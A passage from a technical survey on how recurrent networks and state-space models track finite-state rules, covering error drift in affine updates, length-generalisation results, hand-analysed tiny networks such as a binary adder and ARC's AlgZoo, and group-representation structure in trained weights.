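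Similar evidence exists for rules that have an input at every step. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), the hidden states of networks trained with noise in their activation functions formed separate clusters, and each symbol moved the network from one cluster to another. The networks recovered from small random disturbances and remained accurate on sequences several orders of magnitude longer than those in training. The noise was added to push units towards their extreme values, so these results do not show that ordinary training would produce the same clusters.

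When every step has an input, searching for fixed points of a single symbol's update can miss the states. Take a tanh version of the sign-flipping parity model, with h → tanh(2h) on reading a 0 and h → tanh(−2h) on reading a 1. A 1 must change the state, so neither even nor odd can be a fixed point of its update. The only fixed point of that update is 0, which represents neither state. Two ones in a row restore the parity, so the combined update for 11 has fixed points at ±0.9575. The search should therefore cover whole sequences that return every state of the rule to itself.

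### Random switching around a single fixed point

A network can also produce discrete states without having an attractor for each. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to imitate hidden Markov models, which jump between states at random. The networks received only random numbers as input and had to generate sequences from an alphabet of three symbols, matching the target model's statistics. The simplest target had one state that nearly always emitted the first symbol and another that nearly always emitted the third, and it switched between them with probability 0.05 at each step.

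Without input, the network always settled at the same fixed point, wherever it started, so the two states did not each have their own attractor. With random input, the hidden state moved around a closed loop in one direction. It slowed down in two regions, one for each common output, and moved quickly between them.

Torre and colleagues traced the switching to specific units. Two large groups of neurons accumulate the random input, and each group excites its own members and inhibits the other group. Each group also excites three "kick neurons". While the hidden state is in a slow region, the total input to these neurons is negative, so they output 0. As noise accumulates, the state drifts towards the edge of the region, and the input to three of the kick neurons approaches zero. A small further increase turns them on. They then excite one another and drive the state to the other region.

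The researchers tested this account by intervening on the network. Silencing the kick neurons, or removing the noise that reached them through the larger groups, trapped the state in its current region. Doubling either one made the state overshoot the opposite region. Changing neurons outside the larger groups left the switching intact. The switching looks random only because the network's input is random, and the crossings were almost deterministic. Restarting the network partway across with fresh noise gave nearly the same path each time, while restarting it inside a slow region gave paths that spread apart.

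A fixed-point search alone would have suggested a network with one state. Counting slow regions would also have given the wrong number of states, because for targets with three, four or five states in a chain, the networks reproduced the finer gradations by changing how the output weights lined up with the loop, without adding slow regions.

This task demands less of a network's memory than an exact rule does, because the target changes state at random. A network can switch state by accident and still match the target's statistics. In parity, one accidental switch makes every later answer wrong.

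### Why an affine update cannot correct its errors

The tanh example can have two attractors because its slope varies from 2 at the midpoint to 0.17 near the stored values. An affine update cannot have two, because its slope is the same everywhere.

Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, derive a general limit on fixed points in networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. Such a network is affine within each region of hidden space where the same units are active, and under mild conditions each region contains at most one fixed point. Eight separate fixed points therefore need at least eight regions, and so at least three ReLU units. An affine update has only one region. If it has two fixed points, every point on the line through them is also fixed, so the line is at best a continuous attractor.

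Chung and colleagues prove what this means for a rule with any number of states:

1. Choose an input sequence that returns every state of the rule to itself, such as 11 for parity. A series of affine updates combines into one, so the whole sequence has the effect h → Ah + b.
2. Let c_g be the hidden vector that represents state g. If the model follows the rule exactly, the sequence must return this vector to itself: Ac_g + b = c_g.
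3. Write the same equation for another state, g′, and subtract. The b cancels, leaving A(c_g − c_g′) = c_g − c_g′.
4. The directions that separate the rule's states are all combinations of such differences, so A leaves every one of them unchanged.
5. If the hidden state starts with an error e along these directions, it ends at A(c_g + e) + b = c_g + e. The error is the same size as before.

The proof works because A acts on an error in the same way that it acts on the difference between two states. If the sign-flipping parity model used a factor of −0.9 instead of −1, an error of 0.1 would shrink to 0.09 after one flip, but the distance between even and odd would also shrink, from 2 to 1.8. The error would be just as large relative to that distance.

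A can shrink errors freely in other directions. The theorem also applies only to sequences that preserve every state. In the flip-flop construction from "What the update equation allows", writing a new bit multiplies the old memory by 0, which erases any error in it. Drift is therefore a more serious problem for parity and permutations, where no input erases the past.

Stacking affine layers does not remove the problem. Lower layers receive nothing from the layers above them, so the first layer cannot repair its own state. The argument also applies to a higher layer, for any set of states that share the same hidden vectors in the layers below.

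Chung and colleagues extend the proof to models that use several hidden vectors for one state, provided that the average vectors of different states differ. This condition excludes a model that turns a point by 90° at every 1, so that even corresponds to 0° and 180° and odd to 90° and 270°, because both averages are at the centre of the circle. The original proof still applies to this model, because 1111 returns all four points to where they started.

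A state-dependent update can avoid the theorem's limit, but not every nonlinearity helps. Chung and colleagues trained Elman networks on S3 with different functions in place of tanh. Networks using ReLU, maximum, minimum or a function that sorts pairs of coordinates stayed accurate up to length 1,000. Those using either of two functions that rescale the whole vector failed. Chung and colleagues offer the intuition that rescaling affects nearly all the separating directions equally when the vector has many coordinates. This explanation can't apply in one dimension, where dividing a number by its absolute value turns 1.1 into 1 and removes the error completely.

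### How long a drifting state stays readable

An affine model may not fail immediately. Chung and colleagues measure how close it is to failing by comparing two distances. They run the model on many strings, multiply each hidden state by the output weights, and group the results by the rule's true state at step t. Each group's average is its centroid.

R(t) = the average distance from a result to the centroid of its own group

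M(t) = the smallest distance between two centroids

q(t) = R(t) / M(t)

A result at distance R from its own centroid is at least M − R from any other, so it is certain to be closest to its own when R/M is less than one half. Because R is an average, some strings may cross this limit earlier than others.

For example, suppose the centroids of even and odd are at 1 and −1, so M is 2. At every step the model adds an error of 0.004, upwards in half the strings and downwards in the other half.

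| Step | R | q |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Every answer is right until step 250, so a test at length 60 would not detect the problem. After that, the odd strings that drift upwards and the even strings that drift downwards are on the wrong side of 0, and accuracy falls to 50%. In general, if each step adds an error of size d in a consistent direction, the crossing comes at about step M/(2d), here 2/0.008 = 250. If the errors had random signs at each step, they would mostly cancel, and the accumulated error would typically reach 1 only after about 62,500 steps. The source of the consistent error therefore matters, and "Training experiments on how an automaton forms and what can hide it" examines one candidate, the additive term b.

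### Trained to length 60, tested to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues trained models on parity (also called C2), addition modulo 6 (C6) and S3. Training began with strings of two symbols and moved on to longer ones, up to 60, whenever the model was at least 95% accurate for five epochs in a row. They then tested each model on 2,000 new strings at each length from 100 to 1,000, in steps of 100. They ran 81 combinations of settings and random seeds for every model, rule and number of layers, and reported the best.

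The table gives the greatest length at which accuracy was at least 90%, first for one layer and then for two. "Fail" means the model never mastered the training lengths, and 60 means it mastered them but fell below 90% at every longer length tested. AUSSM is a state-space model whose matrices only rotate the state. Negative Mamba is the version of Mamba with factors between −1 and 1. Gated DeltaNet and KDA (Kimi Delta Attention) add a decay of the old state to DeltaNet. The two gated RNNs differ only in whether the gate can depend on the old hidden state.

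| Model | Update | C2 | C6 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | affine | fail / 60 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
| Mamba-3 | affine | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | fail / 60 |
| AUSSM | affine | 1,000 / fail | 200 / 100 | fail / fail |
| Simplified AUSSM | affine | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Linear RNN | affine | fail / 100 | fail / 60 | fail / fail |
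| Token-gated RNN | affine | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 (same results) | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | fail / 100 | fail / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| tanh RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | state-dependent | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

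Both state-dependent models reached length 1,000 in every setting. Drift does not explain all the affine models' failures, since a model that never mastered length 60 had no reliable state to begin with, and standard Mamba lacks the expressive power for these rules. Even enough expressive power doesn't guarantee success on long sequences. PD-SSM can represent any finite automaton with one layer, but it reached only length 100 on S3.

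Several affine models did last to 1,000, mostly on parity. Parity tolerates uncorrected errors well because its two states can be far apart. If a rule's states are evenly spaced around a circle, a model can tolerate an angular error of 90° with two states but only 30° with six. Chung and colleagues therefore regard parity as a weak test of error correction.

The two-layer token-gated RNN did reach 1,000 steps on S3, but the result depended on the random seed. Over three seeds with the same settings, it averaged 467, with a standard deviation of 462. Both state-dependent models reached 1,000 with every seed. On two further groups, with eight and twelve states, the token-gated RNN never got past 500, while the state-dependent models again reached 1,000. The theorem does not rule out an affine model that lasts for 1,000 steps, since a small enough error takes that long to matter.

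### Injected noise and the crossing point

Chung and colleagues tested whether the models correct errors by adding a little random noise to the hidden state at step 20 and comparing the result with a clean run on the same string. The table gives the later size of the error, as a multiple of its original size, in one-layer models trained on S3.

| Model | Step | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | 0.26 |
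| Mamba-3 | 60 | 0.94 |
| Negative Mamba | 100 | 0.47 |
| Token-gated RNN | 500 | 400 billion |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 | 0.000005 |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 | 0.00004 |

The size of the error alone can be misleading. In the Mamba models, the error shrank because everything in the hidden state decayed, including the differences between the rule's states. In the token-gated RNN, the error grew enormously, but the model was still at least 90% accurate at step 500 because the distances between states had also grown.

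The results for the ratio q are more consistent. In the state-dependent models, q stayed below one half for all 1,500 steps of the test. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN, it started below one half and rose above it before accuracy failed. This means that most of their spread was at first in directions that do not separate the states, but by the time they failed, most of it was in the separating directions, where the theorem rules out correction. In Mamba and Mamba-3, q was above one half from the start, but neither model had learned the task.

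Across 107 runs on S3, the step at which q crossed 0.5 predicted the greatest length a model could handle, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales. Models failed after this crossing, at a median q of 0.97. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 predicted the greatest length about as well, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.90.

This correlation is partly built in, because q and accuracy both depend on whether the same output weights can separate the states at the same steps. Measuring the crossing also requires running the model on long strings with known answers, so it isn't a forecast from behaviour at length 60. The noise experiment and the shift into the separating directions are better evidence for the proposed mechanism. All the tests used groups, and Chung and colleagues leave brackets, code and board games to future work.

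### Permutation scores for Gated DeltaNet-2

Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, report how recent affine models do on larger groups. DeltaNet uses one number, β_t, to control both how much of the old value it erases and how much of the new value it writes. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces it with two vectors, an erase gate b_t and a write gate w_t:

S_t = S_{t-1} D_t (I − (b_t ⊙ k_t) k_tᵀ) + (w_t ⊙ v_t) k_tᵀ

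D_t is a diagonal matrix that lets the old state decay. The update is still affine. As in DeltaNet, the update can act like a reflection only if the erase gate can range up to 2.

The researchers trained models on strings of 128 permutations and tested them on strings of 512. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds. S4 is the group of all permutations of four objects.

| Model | S3 | S4 | A5 | S5 |
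|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, range up to 2 | 45.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| KDA, range up to 2 | 52.4 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, range up to 1 | 18.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, range up to 2 | 74.2 | 28.6 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

Gated DeltaNet-2 is clearly the best of these models, but it still gets a quarter of the S3 answers and nearly all of the S5 answers wrong. Hatamizadeh and colleagues think separate gates make reflections easier to learn. It is unclear from the scores how much of the remaining error comes from drift, because there are no scores for length 128 to compare with. High accuracy at 128 followed by low accuracy at 512 would fit the drift account, but if a model was already poor at 128, it had not learned the rule.

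### The transition condition away from clean states

Because of drift, the transition condition has to hold near the states a model visits as well as at those states. In the drift example, a symbol that should leave the parity unchanged moves the hidden state up by 0.004. The state map classifies positive numbers as even and negative ones as odd. At the clean value −1, the update gives −0.996, which is still odd, so the condition holds. At −0.002, the update gives 0.002, which is even, so the condition fails. A model that starts at −1 and keeps reading this symbol reaches the failing region after about 250 steps.

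The update does not meet the region-based definition given at the start of the report, because it shifts any finite interval around −1 by 0.004, so some points leave the interval. The tanh update does meet it. It maps every number between 0.5 and 1 to a number between 0.76 and 0.97, so even an extra error of 0.03 at every step could never push the hidden state out of the interval.

To test a trained network in this way, an investigator can move its hidden state part of the way from one centroid to another, then run a sequence that returns every state of the rule to itself. If the network corrects errors, the displacement will shrink relative to the distance between the centroids. Swapping hidden states between equivalent histories can also reveal drift if one history is much longer than the other. Late in a long string, replacing a drifted state with one from a short equivalent history may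 correct wrong answers.

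## Reading the rule from the weights of very small networks

In a network with only a few weights, a researcher can work out what the update does to a whole region of hidden states at once, whereas displacing a hidden state and watching whether it returns tests the update at one point at a time. In the best case, this analysis proves that the network follows its rule on strings of every length.

### A binary adder small enough to check by hand

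Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, studied tanh networks with two to four hidden units. The "Boolean logic" in the title is binary addition with a carry, a task for which MIPS produced a program. At each step the network reads one digit from each number, lowest digits first, and outputs one digit of the sum. Only the total of the two input digits matters, so the network's input S is that total, which can be 0, 1 or 2.

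One solution has three hidden units. With h₁′ as the previous value of the first unit, the update is

h₁ = tanh(4S + 2h₁′ − 4.5)

h₂ = tanh(4S + 2h₁′ − 1)

h₃ = tanh(4S + 2h₁′ − 8)

The output is 1 if −h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is positive, and 0 otherwise. Only h₁ affects the next step, so it must hold the carry. Let values from −1 to −0.7 mean "no carry" and values from 0.7 to 1 mean "carry". Because tanh always increases, the two ends of an interval determine where the whole interval goes:

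| Carry before | S | New h₁ | Carry after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | −1.00 | no | 0 |
| no | 1 | −0.99 to −0.96 | no | 1 |
| no | 2 | 0.91 to 0.97 | yes | 0 |
| yes | 0 | −1.00 to −0.99 | no | 1 |
| yes | 1 | 0.72 to 0.91 | yes | 0 |
| yes | 2 | 1.00 | yes | 1 |

All six rows agree with ordinary addition, and every new value of h₁ lies inside the correct interval. The network therefore meets the region-based definition of a match given at the start of the report. In the tightest case, h₁ is about 0.016 from the edge of its interval.

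Anselmi constructed this network by hand. For two hidden units, Anselmi started with trained weights, simplified them by hand, and proved the same kind of result for the simplified network. The proof does not cover the original trained networks, although they passed every test, including all sums of numbers with up to 14 binary digits.

The training also used an unusual loss, which was zero whenever the network gave the right digit a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 and pushed the probability back down if it rose higher. With all 256 sums of two four-digit numbers as training data, the loss reached zero after 8,717 passes. With only 16 sums, it took 302,834 passes and a modified optimizer.

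Anselmi argues that well-optimized networks will inevitably reach such solutions, because the exact solutions form regions of weight space rather than isolated points. This explains why rounding the weights slightly need not break a solution. But a region can still be too small for training to find, so the argument doesn't establish how often training succeeds.

### A trained network with ten parameters

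The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain trained weights without simplifying them by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. Their update is

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)

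and an output matrix turns the final hidden state into one score per position. The inputs are real numbers, so this rule has infinitely many states.

The smallest network that ARC analyses has two hidden units and ten parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must identify the smaller one. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong when the numbers come from a standard normal distribution.

ARC first rescales the hidden units so that V = (1, −1), which doesn't change what the network computes. After the first number, one unit holds x₀ if it is positive and the other holds −x₀ if it is negative. Suppose x₀ is positive. After the second number, the units hold

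first unit = ReLU(x₁ − p x₀)

second unit = ReLU(r x₀ − x₁)

where p and r are the sizes of two recurrent weights. In the trained network p is at most 1 and r is at least 1. The signs of the output weights are such that the first unit favours position 0 and the second favours position 1. The difference between the two scores is therefore

Δ = v × (second unit) − u × (first unit)

with u and v positive, and the network chooses position 1 when Δ is positive. Each ReLU is either on or off, which gives three regions:

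| Region | Units that are on | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below p x₀ | second | v(r x₀ − x₁) |
| x₁ between p x₀ and r x₀ | both | (up + vr)x₀ − (u + v)x₁ |
| x₁ above r x₀ | first | −u(x₁ − p x₀) |

The answer is right in the first region, where x₁ is the smaller number and Δ is positive, and in the last region, where x₀ is smaller and Δ is negative. These conclusions depend only on the signs of the weights and the fact that p ≤ 1 ≤ r.

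The middle region contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer changes. The network is exactly right in this region only if up + vr equals u + v. Negative values of x₀ give three more regions with the same pattern. ARC found that the two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048 in both middle regions.

The error rate follows from this mismatch. The network changes its answer along a line that is very slightly tilted from x₀ = x₁, by about half of 1/2,048 of a radian. Wrong answers come from two thin wedges between the lines, one for positive and one for negative x₀. Since all directions in the plane are equally likely, the expected error rate is

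(1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. If all four recurrent weights had size exactly 1, the coefficients would match and the network would never be wrong.

### Surprise accounting

ARC calls a prediction like this a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of accuracy derived from the network's structure instead of from a sample of its answers. One way to judge it is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. The calculation above takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to measure such a small error rate.

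The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) introduced. It measures how much coincidence remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss costs one bit.

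ARC's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR, which is TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. They later find that the circuit has two halves and that one is the exact negation of the other, so the final OR is always TRUE.

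| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half negates the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The explanation for the ten-parameter network takes about 40 bits. Of these, 14 are for checking ten signs and four weight sizes, 4 are for checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions, and 11 are for each of the two near-equalities. The formulas above imply that the four comparisons repeat the four size checks, so 36 bits should be enough. The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains.

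ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting it. A higher total suggests that the explanation treats something with a common cause as a coincidence. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but it doesn't calculate the amount of optimization separately. The counts also depend on which alternatives one considers possible. For instance, counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the only alternative was an AND gate.

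Checking every region would not work for a network that reads many numbers, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The explanation would soon need more bits than the weights contain. For a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network.

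### The 432-parameter network

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. ARC looked for small groups of units that receive little input from the rest. Units 2 and 4 form one such group, with approximate updates

n₂ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄ ← ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

Together they store the running maximum, the largest number so far (or 0 if every number was negative). To see why, suppose that n₂ + n₄ equals the running maximum M before the network reads x. Then n₂ becomes M. By the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, n₄ becomes max(x, M) − M. Their sum is max(x, M), the new running maximum. Both units start at 0, so the claim holds at every step. For the inputs 0.5, −1, 2 and 1, the units behave as follows:

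| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Units 6 and 7 read from this pair:

n₆ ← ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₇ ← ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

By the same identity, n₇ is the running maximum minus the latest number. Because n₂ lags one step behind, n₆ is the maximum of everything except the previous number, minus the latest number. After the network reads the final 1 in the example, n₇ is 2 − 1 = 1 and n₆ is 1 − 1 = 0. Leaving out the previous number lowers the maximum from 2 to 1, so the previous number was the largest and the second-largest value is 1. Unit 1 combines these four units to get the maximum of everything except the number before the previous one.

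ARC extended this idea by hand-building a network in which 22 hidden units compute all ten of the maxima that leave out one number. It is 99% accurate, but it does not explain the trained network, which has only 16 hidden units. ARC's account covers five of these 16. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network. The equations for the five are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors combine, so the account can't predict that the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 85%.

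Readers of *AlgZoo* have since added partial accounts. One reader fitted the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a linear function of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, using coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The function explained 99.2% of the variation overall, but closer to 95% in some subsets. The reader had not yet examined the other units or found how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

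Martin Keane found that accuracy rises to 100% if every input except the largest two is set to zero, so the smaller numbers must contribute to the errors. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy. The hidden state follows a spiral over successive steps, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. A smaller shift in the hidden state distinguishes lists where the largest number comes first from lists where the second-largest does.

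When asked to turn this into an accuracy estimate derived from the weights, Keane worked out which ReLUs are on at each step. The pattern is quite stable after a large input, and while it is fixed, the remaining updates combine into a single matrix, so the later steps reduce to ordinary linear algebra. Keane's replies do not include an accuracy estimate, however. ARC's published challenge is to produce an estimate that is as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of compute, averaged over versions of the network with noise added to the weights. The noise prevents a method from succeeding through a lucky guess about one network.

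### Group rules as matrices

For groups, the weights have a mathematical structure to look for. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g such that

ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h)

If a network stores ρ of the product so far in its hidden state and multiplies it by the matrix of each new element, the hidden state automatically satisfies the transition condition.

Addition modulo 5 has a representation by rotations. The number n becomes a turn of 72n degrees:

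ρ(n) = [cos 72n°  −sin 72n°]
[sin 72n°  cos 72n°]

At 72° per unit, adding 3 and 4 modulo 5 means turning by 216° and then by 288°. The total of 504° is equivalent to 144°, or two steps of 72°, so the answer is 2. Turning 144° per unit also works, and each such choice of angle per unit is called a frequency.

S3 needs more than rotations about one centre, because the order in which its elements are combined matters. One representation of S3 uses the 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect a triangle. A simpler one, the sign, is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The six-coordinate one-hot code for S3 is also a representation, and it breaks down into a constant, the sign, and two copies of the triangle matrices. Pieces that cannot be broken down further are called irreducible representations, and for modular addition they are the frequencies.

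To check for this structure, one can treat each unit's weights as a function on the group and measure how much of each irreducible representation the function contains. Rangamani (2025) did this in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* for a tanh network with 256 hidden units that adds two numbers modulo 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network answered the rest correctly.

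The network's input weights, output weights and hidden states mainly used the same six of the 56 available frequencies. Several frequencies help because neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart with only one. At a frequency of one turn per 113 numbers, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for its neighbour. Adding the cosines at all six frequencies with equal weight gives 6 for the right answer and 0.16 for its neighbour.

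The input and output matrices needed only 12 dimensions each for perfect accuracy, a cosine and a sine for every frequency. Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.4% or more, while removing them one after another had a growing effect:

| Frequencies removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

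Rangamani describes this as a complete account of how the network solves the task. The account is weakest on the recurrent matrix, which needs 32 dimensions instead of 12 and whose components do not correspond to single frequencies. The analysis shows that the final hidden state contains cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b) at the six frequencies ω, but does not derive how the recurrent weights and tanh produce them. Every input consisted of two numbers and an equals sign, so the network never had to carry a running total through a long sequence.

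### What the proofs cover

The missing step is multiplication. By a standard identity,

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

but a layer that only adds its inputs cannot multiply them. Units that square their input can, in pairs, because yz = ((y + z)² − (y − z)²)/4. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, use units of this kind to study how networks learn to multiply a sequence of k group elements.

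Marchetti and colleagues' proofs about learning cover two-layer networks that receive the whole sequence at once. Under certain conditions, these networks learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order that depends on how strongly each one features in the input code. Longer sequences strengthen a bias towards learning representations with small matrices first, an order that *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had suggested. The conditions include starting weights close to zero, full-batch training, squared-error loss and a polynomial activation. The researchers also assume, without proof, that units stay with their representation while the loss falls.

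These networks are inefficient for long sequences. For addition modulo 5, the construction that solves the task exactly needs 12 hidden units for two inputs and 11,264 for ten.

For recurrent networks, Marchetti and colleagues show only that an efficient solution exists. They take a two-layer network that multiplies two elements and reuse it at every step, so the number of hidden units doesn't depend on the sequence length. The recurrent matrix decodes the product so far and encodes it again as the left-hand input, and the next element becomes the right-hand input. If the units are sorted by representation, the recurrent matrix splits into independent blocks.

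Marchetti and colleagues do not prove that training finds this solution. They call it partial evidence that the recurrent matrix became approximately block-diagonal in recurrent networks trained on pairs of numbers that add separately. Adding these pairs is commutative, so the experiment doesn't test rules where order matters. The construction might also drift over long sequences. When the squares cancel to leave exact products, each input changes the decoded product linearly, so the argument that affine updates can't correct errors applies to it.

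Other proofs relax some conditions on learning but still cover only two inputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that under gradient flow from random starting weights, each unit of a two-layer network almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). For modular addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes each unit's frequency to its random starting weights. Two trained networks can therefore use different frequencies to follow the same rule, so an investigator should compare the type of code rather than the particular frequencies.

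DeltaNet and Mamba-3 can multiply their state by a matrix that depends on the token, so they don't need squares to compose group elements. That matrix is the natural place to look for a representation, such as the reflections that "Training experiments on how an automaton forms and what can hide it" discusses.

### Transition counts in Mamba

An exploratory experiment on modular addition trained a stripped-down Mamba to predict whether the sum of two numbers is divisible by a large prime. The model first fitted its training examples and only later generalized, when its gates became more synchronized across examples. This synchronization does not show which algorithm the model used. The model also had only one state-update step, so the experiment reveals little about how Mamba would carry a running total.

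*From Markov to Laplace* gives a much fuller account of a statistical rule. Each training sequence comes from a new Markov chain, in which the current token determines the probabilities of the next. The model has to estimate those probabilities from the sequence itself. For two tokens, the best prediction that token j comes next is

(n_j + β) / (n + 2β)

where n is the number of times the current token has already been followed by another token, n_j is the number of times that next token was j, and β comes from the distribution that generated the chains. This is called Laplacian smoothing.

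In the history 010010, the current token is 0, and earlier zeros were followed by 1 twice and by 0 once. With β = 1, the probability that 1 comes next is therefore (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. Two histories are equivalent under this rule if they end in the same token and contain the same number of each transition. The number of equivalence classes is unlimited, so the model needs counters.

A single Mamba-2 layer matched the best prediction closely along the whole sequence. The mechanism combines the short convolution with the recurrence:

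1. The convolution covers the current token and the one before it, so its output can identify the latest transition, such as 0 followed by 1.
2. The recurrence adds a matrix for that transition to the state. The decay factor stays close to 1, so earlier counts do not fade.
3. The current token produces a vector that reads out only the transitions starting from that token.
4. The output layer adds β to the counts and turns them into probabilities.

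With a decay factor of exactly 1, the state is a sum over transitions from i to j,

H_t = H₀ + Σ n_ij M_ij

where M_ij is the matrix for that transition and H₀ is a fixed term from the first token. The researchers proved that a simplified Mamba with these parts can reproduce Laplacian smoothing exactly. The simplified model omits the gating and the ReLU functions and turns scores into probabilities differently. When they trained it, the decay factors approached 1 and the readout of irrelevant transitions approached 0, as in the construction.

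As the explanation predicts, full Mamba models failed without the convolution, and when the next token depended on the previous k tokens, they needed a convolution at least k + 1 tokens wide. This is because the state has to record those k tokens together with the one that followed.

The researchers also added a token that marked a switch to a new Markov chain. The model learned a decay factor of 0 at this token and 1 everywhere else, so it erased the old counts exactly when they became useless. The same operation resets the flip-flop in "What the update equation allows".

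Storing counts takes a lot of memory when dependencies are long. The paper proves that for any recurrent model, whatever its depth, the size of the hidden state times its precision must grow in proportion to 2^k for binary sequences.

### Whether tiny networks are a guide to large ones

ARC thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. A large language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to explain such a model completely should be able to explain a 432-parameter network that does only this. Wrong explanations are also easier to detect in small networks. Readers can check the adder's six transitions with a calculator, and they can compare an accuracy estimate for an AlgZoo network with the measured value.

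*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, gives the reason for wanting complete explanations. Without knowing why a network works, nobody can say which new inputs will make it fail. ARC's plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. The director considers the first assumption very likely and the second less likely than not, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

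One reason to doubt that tiny networks are a good guide to larger ones is that the methods have not scaled even within AlgZoo. Checking regions worked for the network with ten parameters, the one with 32 required symmetries, and the analysis stalled at 432. ARC also thinks formal proofs are unrealistic for large networks, because a proof must allow for every interaction between parts, including incidental ones. It prefers estimates that assume parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. Such estimates may need revision, so they lack the certainty that made the adder attractive.

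A second difficulty is that the mechanism can change with model size. In a small Mamba-2 language model, removing the convolution raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 27.55 to 30.68. *From Markov to Laplace* reports that the convolution seemed to matter less as the number of layers grew, and suggests that other layers may take over its role. If so, an investigator who relied on the one-layer account would look at the wrong component in a deep model.

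These arguments are compatible because they concern different uses of small networks. The 432-parameter network is a good test of an interpretability method, since if a method cannot explain it, we have no reason to believe the method can explain everything in a larger network. But it is poor evidence about which mechanism a larger network uses. To find that out, researchers would have to run probes and interventions on the larger network itself.

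ARC's aims have also moved away from the kind of explanation in this section. It regards the unit-by-unit analysis mainly as a warm-up and is looking for algorithms that produce accurate estimates automatically. ARC calls this approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. Such an algorithm could predict a network's accuracy without identifying any of the rule's states in a form people can read.

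## Training experiments on how an automaton forms and what can hide it

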